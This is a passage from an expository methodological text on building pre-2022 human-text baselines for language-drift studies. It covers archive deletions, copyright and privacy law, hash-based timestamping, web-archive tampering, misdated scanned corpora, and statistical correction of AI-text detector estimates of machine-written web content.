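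In June 2026 Digital Content Next, a trade body for US publishers, demanded that Common Crawl stop collecting its members' protected articles and delete those it already held. Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, lists the BBC, The Guardian, the Financial Times and Reuters among the organisations that have asked to opt out, along with more than 900 news sites covered by a single entry from another trade association.

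It is hard to tell what Common Crawl has deleted. In July 2023, The New York Times asked it to remove past articles, and that November the newspaper said it was pleased Common Crawl had complied. Two years later, the journalist Alex Reisner found many Times articles still in the archive. PPC Land quotes Common Crawl's reply that nobody there had ever claimed the work was "instantaneous or complete". A researcher who downloads the 2019 crawls today therefore cannot assume that Times articles have been either kept or removed.

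Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that half of a 2019 baseline comes from large publishers, who use a certain word 4 times per million, and half from small sites, which use it 16 times. The overall rate is 10. By 2025 both groups use the word 30% more often, so a new sample with the same mix gives a rate of 13. Meanwhile the large publishers have persuaded the archive to delete four fifths of their old text. They now make up only a sixth of the baseline, and its rate has become:

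(1/6) × 4 + (5/6) × 16 = 14

A researcher who compared 13 with 14 would report that the word had become 7% rarer, when in fact it had become 30% more common.

If the archive keeps a list of everything it deletes, with the publisher, date and length of each text, researchers can restore the two groups' original weights. This fails when a publisher has removed everything, and it assumes that the surviving texts resemble the deleted ones, which is doubtful when people ask for particular articles to be removed. If 1,000 old articles mention a medicine, 50 of them repeat a false claim about it, and publishers withdraw 30 of those 50, the false share drops from 5% to 2.1% (20 of 970). Errors would then appear to have more than doubled in a later sample with the original 5% error rate.

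The safest course is to copy the texts before anyone deletes them and to work from that copy throughout. The law determines whether researchers may keep the copy or share it with a colleague who wants to check the result.

### What the law lets an archive keep and share

Copyright in the European Union generally lasts for 70 years after the author's death, and American terms are similarly long, so almost everything in a recent baseline is protected. In the United States, archives rely mainly on fair use, a defence that courts judge case by case. A federal appeals court held in 2014 and 2015 that HathiTrust and Google could scan whole books to make them searchable. The public could see only where a word occurred or a short snippet around it, though HathiTrust also gave full texts to readers with print disabilities. The rulings help researchers who want to count words in protected books, but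 do not let them post the books online.

A 2019 EU directive allows research organisations, libraries and museums to copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access, and to keep the copies to verify their results. Publishers cannot forbid this by contract. Others may also mine texts unless the owner has opted out. Under UK legal deposit law, the British Library may copy UK websites without asking permission, but readers generally have to view the copies on the premises of a deposit library.

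Privacy law applies even to public posts. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, except where erasure would seriously impair research or public-interest archiving. It also gives special protection to data about political opinions and religious beliefs, which a study of value drift may well need. Removing names gives only limited protection, because anyone can search for a distinctive sentence online and find its author.

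Publishing word counts instead of texts is one way around both problems. Google Books, HathiTrust and wordfreq all do this. HathiTrust's counts are the most useful for many purposes because they cover each page of each volume separately. Researchers can use them to group books by register or to see whether a word clusters in a few volumes, neither of which is possible with wordfreq's tables.

Counts are enough for measuring vocabulary and some features of style, but they lose most of what a text states. "The council raised fees, not taxes" and "The council raised taxes, not fees" contain the same words. An archive that published only counts could not support a study of factual drift. COHA's paid download is a compromise. It omits ten words out of every two hundred, which leaves 95% of the text readable but makes the copy a poor substitute for the original.

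An archive could also keep the counts for any text it has to delete. With those counts, the researcher in the earlier example could have recovered the true rate of 10 without the deleted articles.

### A right to uncontaminated text

In *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, Burden, Chiodo and colleagues propose a more ambitious remedy. They think the law should guarantee access to old data before a few AI companies become impossible to challenge. They argue that a company that collected its data before 2022 has a training set almost free of machine text, whereas a newcomer has to gather text from a web full of it and risks model collapse. Old date stamps are little help to the newcomer because they are easy to change, and the owners of old data may refuse to sell it.

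They find no existing law that clearly secures access to the data. The EU's AI Act puts duties about data quality on developers, not on those who hold the data. Competition law can force a dominant company to share a resource, but the claimant has to prove both dominance and abuse, and the company can plead copyright, trade secrets or privacy. Germany created a specific claim to data access in 2021, but it has yet to prove effective. Start-ups that depend on investors seldom want to spend years in court against a large technology company.

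Burden and colleagues therefore suggest that a trusted body, such as an international organisation, could hold the old datasets. Developers would pay royalties into a global fund, and non-commercial researchers might have free access. They compare this to international agreements on genetic resources, under which countries share the benefits from plants and other organisms.

A body like that would be valuable to anyone who measures drift, but there are serious objections. The case for urgency rests on model collapse, which experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues suggest developers may be able to avoid. Burden and colleagues acknowledge work to prevent collapse but think it may not be enough. They favour acting early because contamination becomes harder to undo over time.

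Privacy is a harder objection to answer. Burden and colleagues single out email and messaging services as holders of vast amounts of old human text, but people wrote those messages not knowing that a third party might train a model on them. Among other things, they suggest federated learning, in which the developer's model trains where the data are stored and the developer never receives a copy. This would reduce the risk, although a model can still memorise parts of its training data.

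Publishers would object for a different reason. They are trying to have their articles removed from Common Crawl because developers train on them, and a compulsory licence would take away their power to refuse. A scheme limited to measurement would probably meet less resistance, because its users would need counts and dated samples, and no developer would get a new training set.

### Human text or the output of models

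People also disagree about what archivists should save. In New Scientist in 2025, Rajiv Pant stressed the danger of losing track of which text people had written, while Mark Graham wanted to record the models as well, by regularly asking chatbots questions and keeping the answers.

The case for giving old human text priority is that it can't be replaced if the last copy is lost, as could happen to a local newspaper's website from 2016. But outsiders can't replace the output of many older models either, because companies withdraw old versions of their chatbots. Once a company withdraws a version from 2023, for example, outsiders can no longer use it to generate text.

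That matters for a baseline because researchers need to know how often a model used a word before they can work out how much machine text a sample contains. In the earlier example, people use a word 10 times per million, and it appears 28 times per million in a later sample. If the models of the time used it 190 times per million and human usage has not changed, the machine share is (28 − 10) / (190 − 10) = 10%. If nobody kept any output from those models and a researcher instead tested a newer one that uses the word 40 times per million, the same calculation would give (28 − 10) / (40 − 10) = 60%.

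Saved answers are also an imperfect guide, because people edit what a chatbot gives them and ask for product descriptions and cover letters more often than an archivist's list of questions might suggest. But a thousand 500-word answers a day come to only about 180 million words a year, or roughly a gigabyte of plain text, so an archive would have to give up hardly any old human writing to store them.

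## Proving when a text was written and that it has not changed

A text belongs in a baseline if it existed before the cut-off date, if nobody has changed it since, and if a person wrote it. Evidence for one of these conditions often doesn't establish the other two. A library that received a printed book in 2018 can show that the book existed by then and what it said, but the book may be a machine translation. An essayist may truthfully say that she used no AI in an essay she wrote in 2024, after the cut-off. Proof that a file has not changed since somebody saved it in 2025 doesn't rule out earlier changes.

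A dated fingerprint of a text proves only that the text existed by that date. Human authorship has to be inferred from what machines could do at the time. *Future-Proof Digital Timestamping* (2021), a post on a personal blog, describes putting such a fingerprint of a journal on record before AI could have generated it, and concludes that this "proves it was written by a human". Although GPT-3 had been available to developers for more than a year by then, the inference is still a good one for a long private journal. It would be weaker for a product description.

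### Building a date from witnesses

Researchers usually start with the date given in a byline, on a title page or in a file's properties. Whoever controls the text can set that date, so researchers then look for evidence that someone other than the author or publisher recorded the text at a known time. This evidence can be a web archive's capture, a printed copy in a deposit library, or a checksum (a short fingerprint of a file) that somebody published at the time. A web capture from 2018 has to match the text's wording as well as its address, since the page may have had different text then.

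Suppose a news article is dated March 14, 2016. The Wayback Machine first saved its present wording on June 2, 2018, and Common Crawl first saved it on February 20, 2019. A cautious researcher uses the latest of the three dates, because all the evidence supports the article's existence by then. If each archive has a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 100 for the June 2018 date, which relies on one archive.

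This rule would exclude good texts if applied blindly. If a third archive first saved the article in 2025, the latest date would fall after the cut-off, even though the third capture doesn't make the other two less reliable. It is better to decide in advance how many independent operators to require, and to use the date by which that many had the text. Twenty captures by one archive count as one operator, and a copy that one archive received from another does not add a second.

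All this evidence gives only the latest date a text could have been written. That is enough to apply a cut-off, but measuring a yearly trend also requires an earliest date. Otherwise, an article from 2005 that an archive first saved in 2019 will count as language from 2019. The content sometimes gives an earliest date. For example, a text that uses the name "Covid-19" was written, or at least edited, after the World Health Organization announced that name in February 2020.

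Finally, researchers need a record of who has held each file and what they did to it. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes a good example, a corpus of about 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918. Kocur published a list of every file as it stood on the day the collection was frozen, and a ledger of which institution digitised each document. A second ledger records each text the filters rejected and the filter settings at the time, so that the program can reconsider those texts if someone later loosens a filter.

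For the article above, a usable provenance record might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Identifier | news-2016-00417 |
| Author, translator, editor | Staff reporter; no translator; editor unknown |
| Publisher, place, language, register | Local newspaper, Ohio, English, news |
| Claimed date and where it appears | March 14, 2016, in the byline |
| Latest possible date and witnesses | February 20, 2019; Wayback Machine and Common Crawl |
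| Independent operators | 2 |
| Earliest possible date and reason | March 12, 2016, the day of the meeting it reports |
| Checksum of the file as downloaded | SHA-256 value |
| Checksum of the cleaned text | SHA-256 value, with the name and version of the cleaning program |
| Timestamp proof | Proof file, December 2026 |
| Known later material | Correction note; box of links to newer stories, removed |
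| Custody | Downloaded from Common Crawl on December 3, 2026; cleaned on December 4 |
| Evidence about who wrote it | Named reporter; nothing known about software used |
| Rights | In copyright; text not for redistribution |

The second-to-last field will often be nearly empty, but it is worth including because it keeps readers from mistaking a well-documented date for evidence about the author.

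### Hashes, hash trees and timestamps

The checksums in such a record are usually cryptographic hashes. A hash function turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length. SHA-256, the most common one, produces a number usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash, so a file that still gives the hash recorded in 2019 is the same file. Replacing a straight quotation mark with a curly one changes the hash, so the record needs one hash for the original download and another for the cleaned text.

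A hash tree lets one short number stand for a whole collection. With four documents, A, B, C and D, and H for the hash function, the calculation is:

1. Hash each document: H(A), H(B), H(C), H(D).
2. Join the hashes in pairs and hash each pair: P = H(H(A) + H(B)) and Q = H(H(C) + H(D)), where "+" means writing one after the other.
3. Hash the two results together: root = H(P + Q).

Changing a comma in any document changes the root. To show that C belongs to the collection, its owner needs only C, H(D), P and the root. Anyone can hash C, join the result with H(D) to get Q, join P with Q, and check that the final hash equals the root. The check doesn't require seeing A, B or D, which is useful when the other documents are private or in copyright. The proof stays short as the collection grows, because each doubling adds only one hash. For 750 million documents, it contains 30 hashes, or less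 than a kilobyte.

A hash doesn't contain a date, so someone has to attest when it existed. Under RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, the owner sends a hash to a timestamping authority, which adds the time and signs both without seeing the document. Users have to trust the authority not to backdate its signatures and to keep its signing key safe. They also need to renew old timestamps before the cryptography behind them becomes weak.

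OpenTimestamps, a free service that the programmer Peter Todd released in 2016, does not rely on a single authority. It combines many people's hashes into a tree and puts the root into a transaction on Bitcoin's public ledger. Each block of the ledger contains the hash of the previous block, so a forger who wanted to alter an old entry would have to redo the large amount of computation behind every later block. The times on the blocks are generally accurate to within a few hours, which is close enough to date a corpus.

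Timestamps also need maintenance. *timestamping through the Singularity*, an essay about protecting the historical record from a future AI that might falsify it, lists the exact data, the hashes, the proof files, the ledger and an unbroken hash function as things that must survive. Researchers partially broke SHA-1, an older hash function, in 2017 by producing two different files with the same hash. This is less serious for old text, because making such a pair is much easier than matching a hash that someone else published years ago. Storing a second hash from a different function still guards against one function failing, and it takes almost no space or effort.

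### Why a new timestamp cannot date old text

If researchers timestamp a copy of a 2021 article in December 2026, they prove only that the article existed by then. A forger could write a fake 2021 article that same month and get an equally valid timestamp. Project Timestamper's work on Common Crawl in 2026 has the same limit. It can protect the crawls against later tampering, but the claim that a page was captured in 2019 still depends on Common Crawl's records and on whoever kept copies of them.

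Most of the proof therefore depends on older records, some of which were not made for this purpose. Common Crawl's index includes a hash for every page it captured, so a laboratory that can show it downloaded the 2019 index in 2019 has evidence that later deletions or edits cannot affect. Wikipedia publishes checksums with its dumps, and people outside Wikipedia hold copies of these checksums from 2022.

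In the largest deliberate effort, in 2017, Todd combined the hashes of 750 million files from the Internet Archive into one tree and recorded its root in a Bitcoin transaction. According to Digital Journal's *Internet Archive ‘carbon dated’ using Bitcoin technology*, the files included books, films, songs, documents and software, but the work on the Wayback Machine's page captures was unfinished, so the title of Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive* overstates the coverage. The public page that supplied the individual proofs later went offline for more than five years. The root is still in the ledger, but connecting a book to it requires either the book's proof or the other hashes in their original order.

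Edwards (2020), in *Fake video threatens to rewrite history. Here's how to protect it*, proposed a "cryptographic ark" of films, music, books, periodicals and archived websites from the twentieth century. He suggested a date of about January 1, 2022, and hoped that people a century later could use the ark to check that a recording came from before anyone could easily fake it. Edwards acknowledged that fakes would receive timestamps too, so an early date would only make a recording more likely to be genuine.

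He also worried that forgers would invent supporting material for a fake, such as news reports from the same week, and explain its absence from the archives by claiming that someone had deleted it. Gaps in the archives make that excuse plausible. A baseline can avoid this problem by excluding any text without an early record of its existence, though most of the texts excluded are probably genuine.

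### When a web archive shows the wrong text

Archive captures are the most useful evidence for web text, but they have faults, the simplest of which concerns the date. If an archive saved a page in 2019, the capture shows what the page said in 2019, even if the byline is dated 2015. *The Power to Never Be Wrong* (Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that news sites often change articles after publication, frequently by more than a corrected typo and without telling readers. Someone studying factual drift who filed the 2019 wording under 2015 could miss such a change.

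A capture can also display material from after its own date. An archived page is made up of text, images, scripts and other files, some of which may be missing from the archive or may load from the live web. *Rewriting History*, a 2017 paper by Lerner, Kohno and Roesner, describes a 2011 capture of reuters.com that relied on a second web domain nobody owned any more. The researchers bought the domain and could then replace a headline and pictures for everyone who viewed that capture. They switched the demonstration off afterwards.

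The attack changed what visitors saw but not the stored files, and in most cases only the owner of a particular domain could have carried it out. The Wayback Machine responded by stopping browsers from loading live material into old pages and by adding a feature that shows the date of each part of a page. But when Kirchner and colleagues tested eight web archives, all had weaknesses that would let a site's owner influence what a capture shows, in some cases after the archive had made it.

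Tampering with archived web pages poses little risk to a study of word use, because few people would alter a page to change how often a word appears. The risk is greater for a study of disputed facts, because a company or government might want its old statements to disappear. Researchers can avoid much of this risk by taking text from the archive's stored files instead of from the page displayed in a browser, and by comparing copies from two archives.

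An archive's operator can also alter captures. In February 2026, Wikipedia editors found evidence that the operator of archive.today, which is unrelated to the Internet Archive, had changed some saved pages. *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* (Mitchsavl, 2026) reports that an alias of the operator had been replaced with the name of a blogger whose site archive.today was attacking. Heise's *Hundreds of thousands of links* says the apparent motive was to discredit the blogger.

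English Wikipedia had linked to the service almost 700,000 times when its editors decided to remove the links. The main objection to removing them was that many of the sources survive nowhere else. One editor pointed out that the evidence of tampering came from a single dispute, and most of the other captures may well be accurate. But outsiders can't check them, which is a problem for a baseline. If someone else had kept hashes of the captures, anyone could now tell which had changed.

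### Old books with newer text inside them

Nobody can edit a printed volume that has been on a library shelf since 1890, but researchers mostly work from digital copies, which they select by catalogue dates that can be wrong. In the Polish corpus, 331 files from a collection that should have ended in 1918 contained the word "hitler". Kocur also checked 3,978 documents from outside the Polish digital libraries and found 40 with suspicious origins, none of which were apparent from the catalogue's date field. These included 13 scans from collections of modern books for lending.

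Two matching date fields do not necessarily confirm a text's date, because they may share a source. The year in the catalogue matched the year in the document's identifier for 98.6% of the files that had one, but both probably came from the same library.

The wording of a text can be newer than the date recorded for the work. One of Kocur's sources classifies books by the literary period of the original, so it let through 79 translations that are still in copyright, as well as 11 volumes of Proust translated into Polish in the late 1930s. Scanned books can also contain text added after printing. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) had to remove library ownership stamps, catalogue numbers and notes about donors from English books printed before 1914. They also mention a model trained on nineteenth-century London texts that produces the phrase "Digitized by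 Google".

Classical Chinese texts are harder to date because many files have no publication date and the written language changed slowly. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a collection meant to contain only text from before 1424. Its compiler later found that 19% of the documents included editorial material from the eighteenth century, though the underlying works may all have been written before the cutoff.

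That does not mean that 19% of the words were late. Suppose the editors' additions made up 5% of the text in the affected documents, or 0.95% of the whole collection. If the original authors used a certain word 2 times per million and the editors used it 100 times, the measured rate would be:

0.9905 × 2 + 0.0095 × 100 ≈ 2.9

Less than 1% of the text would have raised the word's frequency by almost half.

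Liu's own first attempt also misdated books. A program dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines, and it mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, for the sixth-century Liang dynasty. Liu rebuilt the corpus to end at 1840 and deleted passages that contained later names and dates. A second search for most of those names found nothing, but this only confirmed that the deletion had worked. A search for other signs of later writing found prefaces from the 1840s, at least four books that appear to be later than 1840, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its editor of 1924. When cleaning a corpus, it is therefore better to hold back some markers and use them only for the final check.

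Scanning can introduce errors that look like wrong dates. Kocur's search for late years flagged an encyclopedia because the scanned text had 1989 where the printed page had 1289. Genuine old text can also mention future years, as in a 1908 notice about a loan that would run until 1968. Deleting every document that contains a late year would remove both texts.

Scrambled text was a bigger problem than misread letters. Kocur tried to correct 20 short passages by hand. In 11 of them, only 0.68% of characters were wrong. The other 9 could not be corrected, mostly because the text-recognition software had mixed lines from neighbouring columns or articles. With so small a sample, the true share of such passages could plausibly be from a quarter to two thirds. Mixing lines changes word counts relatively little but breaks up sentences, so it matters most for studies of grammar or factual claims.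 A hash does not detect these errors, because it only verifies that the file has not changed since the scan.

### From a date to a human author

Dendro, a small dataset from August 2026 covering 5,034 arXiv papers, shows how far dates can support the third claim. Its software estimates the probability that a person wrote a text from which archives had a record of it and when, without examining the prose. It counts the number of archive operators rather than the number of captures. For a typical abstract from 2017, the estimate is 99.5%, with a 90% interval from 85% to nearly 100%.

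The interval is so wide because arXiv is the only source of evidence for the dates. Dendro flags every record as resting on a single operator, and according to its documentation, anyone who compromised arXiv could change every date. Dendro labels 2,500 papers from before 2021 as "low-background", which requires the lower end of the interval to be at least 80%. No paper in the dataset would qualify at a threshold of 90%.

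Dendro's central estimate of 99.5% is less certain than its decimal place implies. It is little more than 100% minus the share of machine text that Dendro assumes for 2017, which is about 0.4%. That share comes from an assumed curve for how common machine text was in each year. A different curve would give the same paper a different probability, even with the same archival evidence.

The documentation describes the dates as those of first submission, but many do not match the year and month of submission at the start of the paper's arXiv identifier. "Gap-planar Graphs", for instance, has an identifier from August 2017 but is dated February 28, 2019, which is probably when the record last changed. This is harmless when the dates are used for a cut-off, because the later date is safer, but it would put the abstract in the wrong year in a study of yearly trends.

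An AI detector seems to offer a more direct answer, but it can't certify a single document either. Suppose a detector catches 95% of machine texts and correctly passes 99% of human ones. (Real error rates vary a great deal with the kind of text and the model that produced it.) What its verdict means depends on how common machine text was to begin with:

| Machine share of the texts tested | Chance that a flagged text is machine-written | Chance that a passed text is machine-written |
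|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 32% | 0.03% |
| 33% | 98% | 2.4% |

In the first row, about two thirds of the flagged texts are human. In the second row, about one in 40 of the texts that pass came from a machine. Interpreting the detector's results therefore requires an assumption about how common machine-written text is, as Dendro does. The detector also cannot show when a text was written, since a text that a person wrote last week should pass as easily as one from 2015.

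Using an AI-text detector to clean the baseline can bias it. The human texts that the detector wrongly removes will tend to be those that most resemble chatbot prose, including those with many of the words chatbots overuse. Those words would then look rarer before 2022 than they were, and their later rise would look steeper. For an old document with two early records of its text, it is safer to keep the document and ignore the detector.

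Better evidence of authorship comes from records of the writing process, such as successive drafts, an editor's letters or the revision history of a shared file. These can be forged too, and few archives keep them. They are worth looking for when a conclusion depends on a single document, as in a dispute over who first made a claim. Researchers can't search for such records for every text in a corpus of millions, so they have to rely on dates and an estimate of how much machine-generated text existed at the time.

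## Sampling later text and estimating how much of it is machine-written

To find drift, researchers compare the baseline with a later sample that ideally differs only in date. A sample from 2026, for example, should match the baseline in source, register, language, topic and length, and researchers should use the same software to extract both from web pages. They also need to estimate how much of the later sample is machine-written, because otherwise they cannot tell whether machine text has replaced human text or people have adopted patterns from language models.

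### How mismatches imitate drift

| Mismatch in | Example | What then looks like drift |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Large newspapers are in the baseline but have since blocked the crawler | Edited prose seems to give way to casual prose |
| Register | The later sample has more product pages | Writing seems to become more enthusiastic |
| Language | The later sample has more pages that mix English with another language | Detectors flag more pages |
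| Topic | Only the later sample comes from an election year | Political attitudes seem to harden |
| Length | Later texts are longer | Vocabulary seems less varied, since long texts repeat more words |
| Extraction software | The old program kept menus and the new one removes them | "Login" and "Home" seem to fall out of use |

A detector can mistake human text that mixes languages for machine writing. Visokay and colleagues ran Open Pangram, a free detector from the company Pangram, on web pages from before 2022, which they treat as human-written. It flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. At those rates, if mixed pages grew from 10% to 20% of a sample written entirely by people, the flagged share would rise from 6.9% to 9.3%.

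Text length can affect two detectors in opposite ways. On the old pages written only in English, Open Pangram flagged 3.7% of the shortest texts and 5.9% of the longest, while Binoculars flagged 6.9% of the shortest and 1.3% of the longest. If the later sample has longer pages, machine text will seem to have increased when measured with Open Pangram and decreased when measured with Binoculars.

Register may also affect detector scores. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that scores from two commercial detectors rose with the share of academic vocabulary in a text, even after allowing for length. The analysis pooled original texts with machine rewrites, so it is weak evidence about purely human writing.

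A difference in extraction software between the two periods is the easiest mismatch to overlook. Common Crawl offers each page both as raw HTML and as plain text that still includes menus and footers. Programs such as trafilatura try to keep only the main text. If menus make up a fifth of the words on a page, a word that occurs 20 times per million in the articles will occur only 16 times per million in the plain text. Researchers can avoid this by re-extracting the text for both periods from the raw HTML with the same version of the same program.

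When the samples still differ, researchers can reweight the later one to match the baseline's mix, if it contains every kind of text in that mix. Visokay and colleagues did something similar to compare types of web address. In August 2026 they estimated that 29.5% of .com pages and 5.8% of .gov pages contained AI text. If the .com and .gov pages had the same mix of languages, lengths and link positions, the figures would have been 26.4% and 7.5%. But the kinds of page they observed on .gov made up only 22.5% of that common mix, so they had to use their model to predict the rest.

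A study can also match later text too closely to the baseline. If chatbots lead people to write longer pages, matching on length removes part of the effect the study is looking for. Following the same websites through both periods keeps the mix of sources constant, but it leaves out every site founded since, and those sites may contain most of the machine-written text. A sensible compromise is to publish the comparison both with and without adjustments for features that language models could have changed.

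### All pages online or only new ones

A crawl from 2026 contains many pages that people wrote before ChatGPT existed, so the machine-written share of everything online is much lower than the share of what is being published now. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Pew Research Center, gives both figures for English. In July 2026, Open Pangram flagged 10% of all the pages sampled and 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's release. Dolezal and colleagues also found 35% for newly published websites. The Pew figure of 35% covers only pages with a publication date in their code, which by Pew's estimate make up 10% to 15% of each crawl and are not a random sample.

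The machine-written share of all pages in a crawl can rise even when the share among new pages stays the same. If 35% of new pages and no old ones are machine-written, the overall share rises from 10.5% to 14% when new pages grow from 30% to 40% of the crawl. Visokay and colleagues cite an analysis by Graphite, a search-marketing firm, in which the machine-written share of newly published English articles was roughly flat from early 2025 to early 2026. Over the same period, their own estimate for all pages was rising faster than ever.

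Researchers should sample all pages to study what people may come across online, but new pages are better for studying how people write now. A researcher who limits the later sample to pages less than a year old should do the same for the baseline, because a crawl from 2019 includes about a decade of older writing.

Bestvater and colleagues' word counts show how page age can complicate a comparison. They counted 27 words and phrases that chatbots favour, such as "delve" and "tapestry", in pages published after ChatGPT's release. The rate rose from 11.9 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 26.0 in early 2026. But in early 2023 such pages were at most a few months old and probably few, whereas by 2026 some were more than three years old. Nearly all of the rise had happened by early 2024, when the rate was 25.7, although the flagged share of .com pages more than doubled after that. The series starts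 after ChatGPT's release, so it has no pre-AI baseline.

### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

A detector misses some machine text and flags some human text. The share it flags is therefore:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives what statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

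Bestvater and colleagues report that Open Pangram flagged 1.09% of .com pages in January 2021 and 9.35% in January 2026 (each figure is a six-month average). If every flag in 2021 was a mistake, specificity is 98.91%. The study gives no sensitivity, so we have to assume one:

- at a sensitivity of 0.90, the true share in 2026 is (0.0935 − 0.0109) / (0.90 − 0.0109) ≈ 9.3%
- at a sensitivity of 0.60, it is (0.0935 − 0.0109) / (0.60 − 0.0109) ≈ 14%

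At 0.90 the two kinds of error almost cancel out, so the corrected figure is nearly the same as the raw one. At 0.60 the true share is 1.5 times the raw figure.

Tests of Open Pangram do not show which value is closer. In *IdeaLens* (2026), the detector caught an average of 81.8% of model-written documents across 19 test sets. It caught almost all the documents in some sets, but none of 200 that had been "humanized" to disguise their origin. Epoch AI, a research group, tested two detectors, which nearly always caught text from a plain prompt but missed much of the text in which a model had imitated a particular author.

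Sensitivity also depends on what counts as machine-written. *SnapJudge* (2026) reports that Open Pangram flagged 6% of human texts when a model had polished a tenth of the sentences, 65% after heavy polishing and 76% after a full rewrite. Light editing is probably common. In an OpenAI study cited by Pangram, two thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT were to change text that the user had supplied. Researchers therefore have to decide whether a page with a few polished sentences counts as machine-written, and then use a sensitivity measured on the kind of text they include.

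Some studies avoid the problem by assuming that the detector misses no machine-written text. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) makes this assumption for scientific papers on arXiv and takes its false-positive rate from papers from 2020 to 2022. For the .com pages, the same assumption would give an estimate of 8.4%, which is best read as a lower limit.

The correction is least reliable when machine text is rare. In early 2023 Open Pangram flagged 1.63% of .com pages, which corresponds to a true share of 0.6% at a sensitivity of 0.90 and the earlier false-positive rate of 1.09%. If the false-positive rate had risen to 1.63% by then, the true share would be zero. When the flagged share is below the false-positive rate, the formula gives a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the same correction to count similar comments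 in peer reviews, sets negative estimates to zero.

That study also shows how to include uncertainty about the error rates. Its sensitivity estimate of 87.1% came from only 70 examples, so the researchers repeated the whole calculation 10,000 times, each time redrawing the papers at random and varying the sensitivity and specificity within the range that chance could produce. The spread of the results gives the margin of error. Any study that uses a detector can easily do the same, but the method assumes that the error rates are the same for every text.

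### An estimate for the whole crawlable web

Visokay and colleagues (October 2026) let the error rates differ between kinds of page. They drew about 20,000 domains from each of 71 Common Crawl snapshots, dated January 2019 to August 2026, and then picked pages at random within each domain. The domains were sampled in six tiers, based on how many other well-linked domains link to them. The study kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text (about 80 English words), a threshold that 58% of Common Crawl's captures meet. The remaining 5.1 million pages were weighted to represent all pages that meet the threshold.

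Open Pangram scored every page, and Binoculars also scored those with English text. Binoculars measures how predictable a text is to language models and doesn't learn from labelled examples, so it should make different mistakes from Open Pangram. The researchers had set both detectors to flag 1% of human text in standard test collections, but Open Pangram flagged far more on real web pages (the 4.5% and 28.5% above). A specificity measured on a test collection may therefore be badly wrong for a particular corpus.

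To measure specificity on the web, they used the 30 snapshots from before 2022 as controls and treated nearly all flags there as false positives. They could measure sensitivity only on collections of known machine text. They excluded any collection used to train a detector, because including those would have raised Open Pangram's apparent sensitivity on fully generated English from 0.725 to 0.899 and lowered the final estimate by about a fifth.

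A Bayesian model then combined this information. It started with a range of plausible values for the true machine-written share and for the detectors' error rates on each kind of page, then narrowed those ranges to the combinations that fit the data. The final estimate therefore reflects uncertainty about the detectors. The model also allowed each detector's accuracy to change once, after the control period, because newer language models may be harder or easier to detect.

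In August 2026, an estimated 23.6% of pages contained text that AI had generated or edited (95% interval: 22.9% to 24.4%). The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
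| .net | 20.4% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| On the most-linked domains | 11.6% |
| On the least-linked domains | 27.5% |
| 300 words or more | 30.2% |
| Under 150 words | 15.2% |

The two least-linked tiers, which are mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, accounted for 79% of the increase since December 2021. They also contain 70% of the pages, so growth there was only somewhat faster than elsewhere. A later sample of mostly small sites will contain much more machine text than one of universities and national newspapers, even if both are from the same month.

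The figure for pages without English is the least reliable in the table. The detector's information page, Pangram's *editlens_Llama-3.2-3B*, lists English as its only language, and in tests the detector caught 36% of machine text in other languages. The estimate for these pages ranged from 13.3% to 18.4%, depending on the model's settings.

The narrow interval around 23.6% also understates the uncertainty, because it depends on the assumption that accuracy changed only once. Assuming no change gives an estimate of 27.7% but fits the data much worse. When the researchers let accuracy change gradually in a small trial, the final level ranged from 9% to 22%. More flags can mean more machine text or more mistakes, and the data are not enough to separate the two. The result relies mostly on one detector, Open Pangram, because the second, Binoculars, flagged only 8% to 13% of the recent pages that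 Open Pangram flagged, and the model estimated that Binoculars' accuracy on web pages was close to chance.

These are also shares of pages, whereas the calculation that separates replacement from adoption needs a share of words. Longer pages are more likely to contain machine-written text, which makes its share of words higher than its share of pages. If short, medium and long pages averaged 100, 220 and 1,000 words, and every page with machine-written text were entirely machine-written, the machine share of words would be about 28%. Many of those pages are only partly machine-written, so the actual share would be lower.

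### Why Pew's figure is so much lower

Bestvater and colleagues also used Common Crawl and Open Pangram, taking 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 snapshots. They found AI text on 10% of pages in July 2026, whereas Visokay and colleagues estimate 32.8% for English-only pages a month later. At the rate the AI share of English pages was growing, the extra month explains less than one percentage point of the difference.

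Most of the gap between the Pew figure, which is uncorrected, and Visokay and colleagues' estimate must arise before error correction. The settings that Visokay and colleagues' model arrived at imply that Open Pangram catches more than nine in ten machine-written English pages, so their flagged share before correction would also have been around a third.

Much of the difference between the two estimates comes from which pages each study counts. Pew describes no minimum length, so its sample presumably includes login screens, lists of links and nearly empty pages. If 58% of English pages have enough text to qualify for Visokay and colleagues' study, and the detector flags none of the rest, their estimate of 32.8% falls to about 19% of all English pages (0.58 × 32.8%). Pew may also have counted pages that mix English with another language. Including those pages would lower Visokay and colleagues'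 estimate to about 27.6% before the adjustment for short pages and 16% after it.

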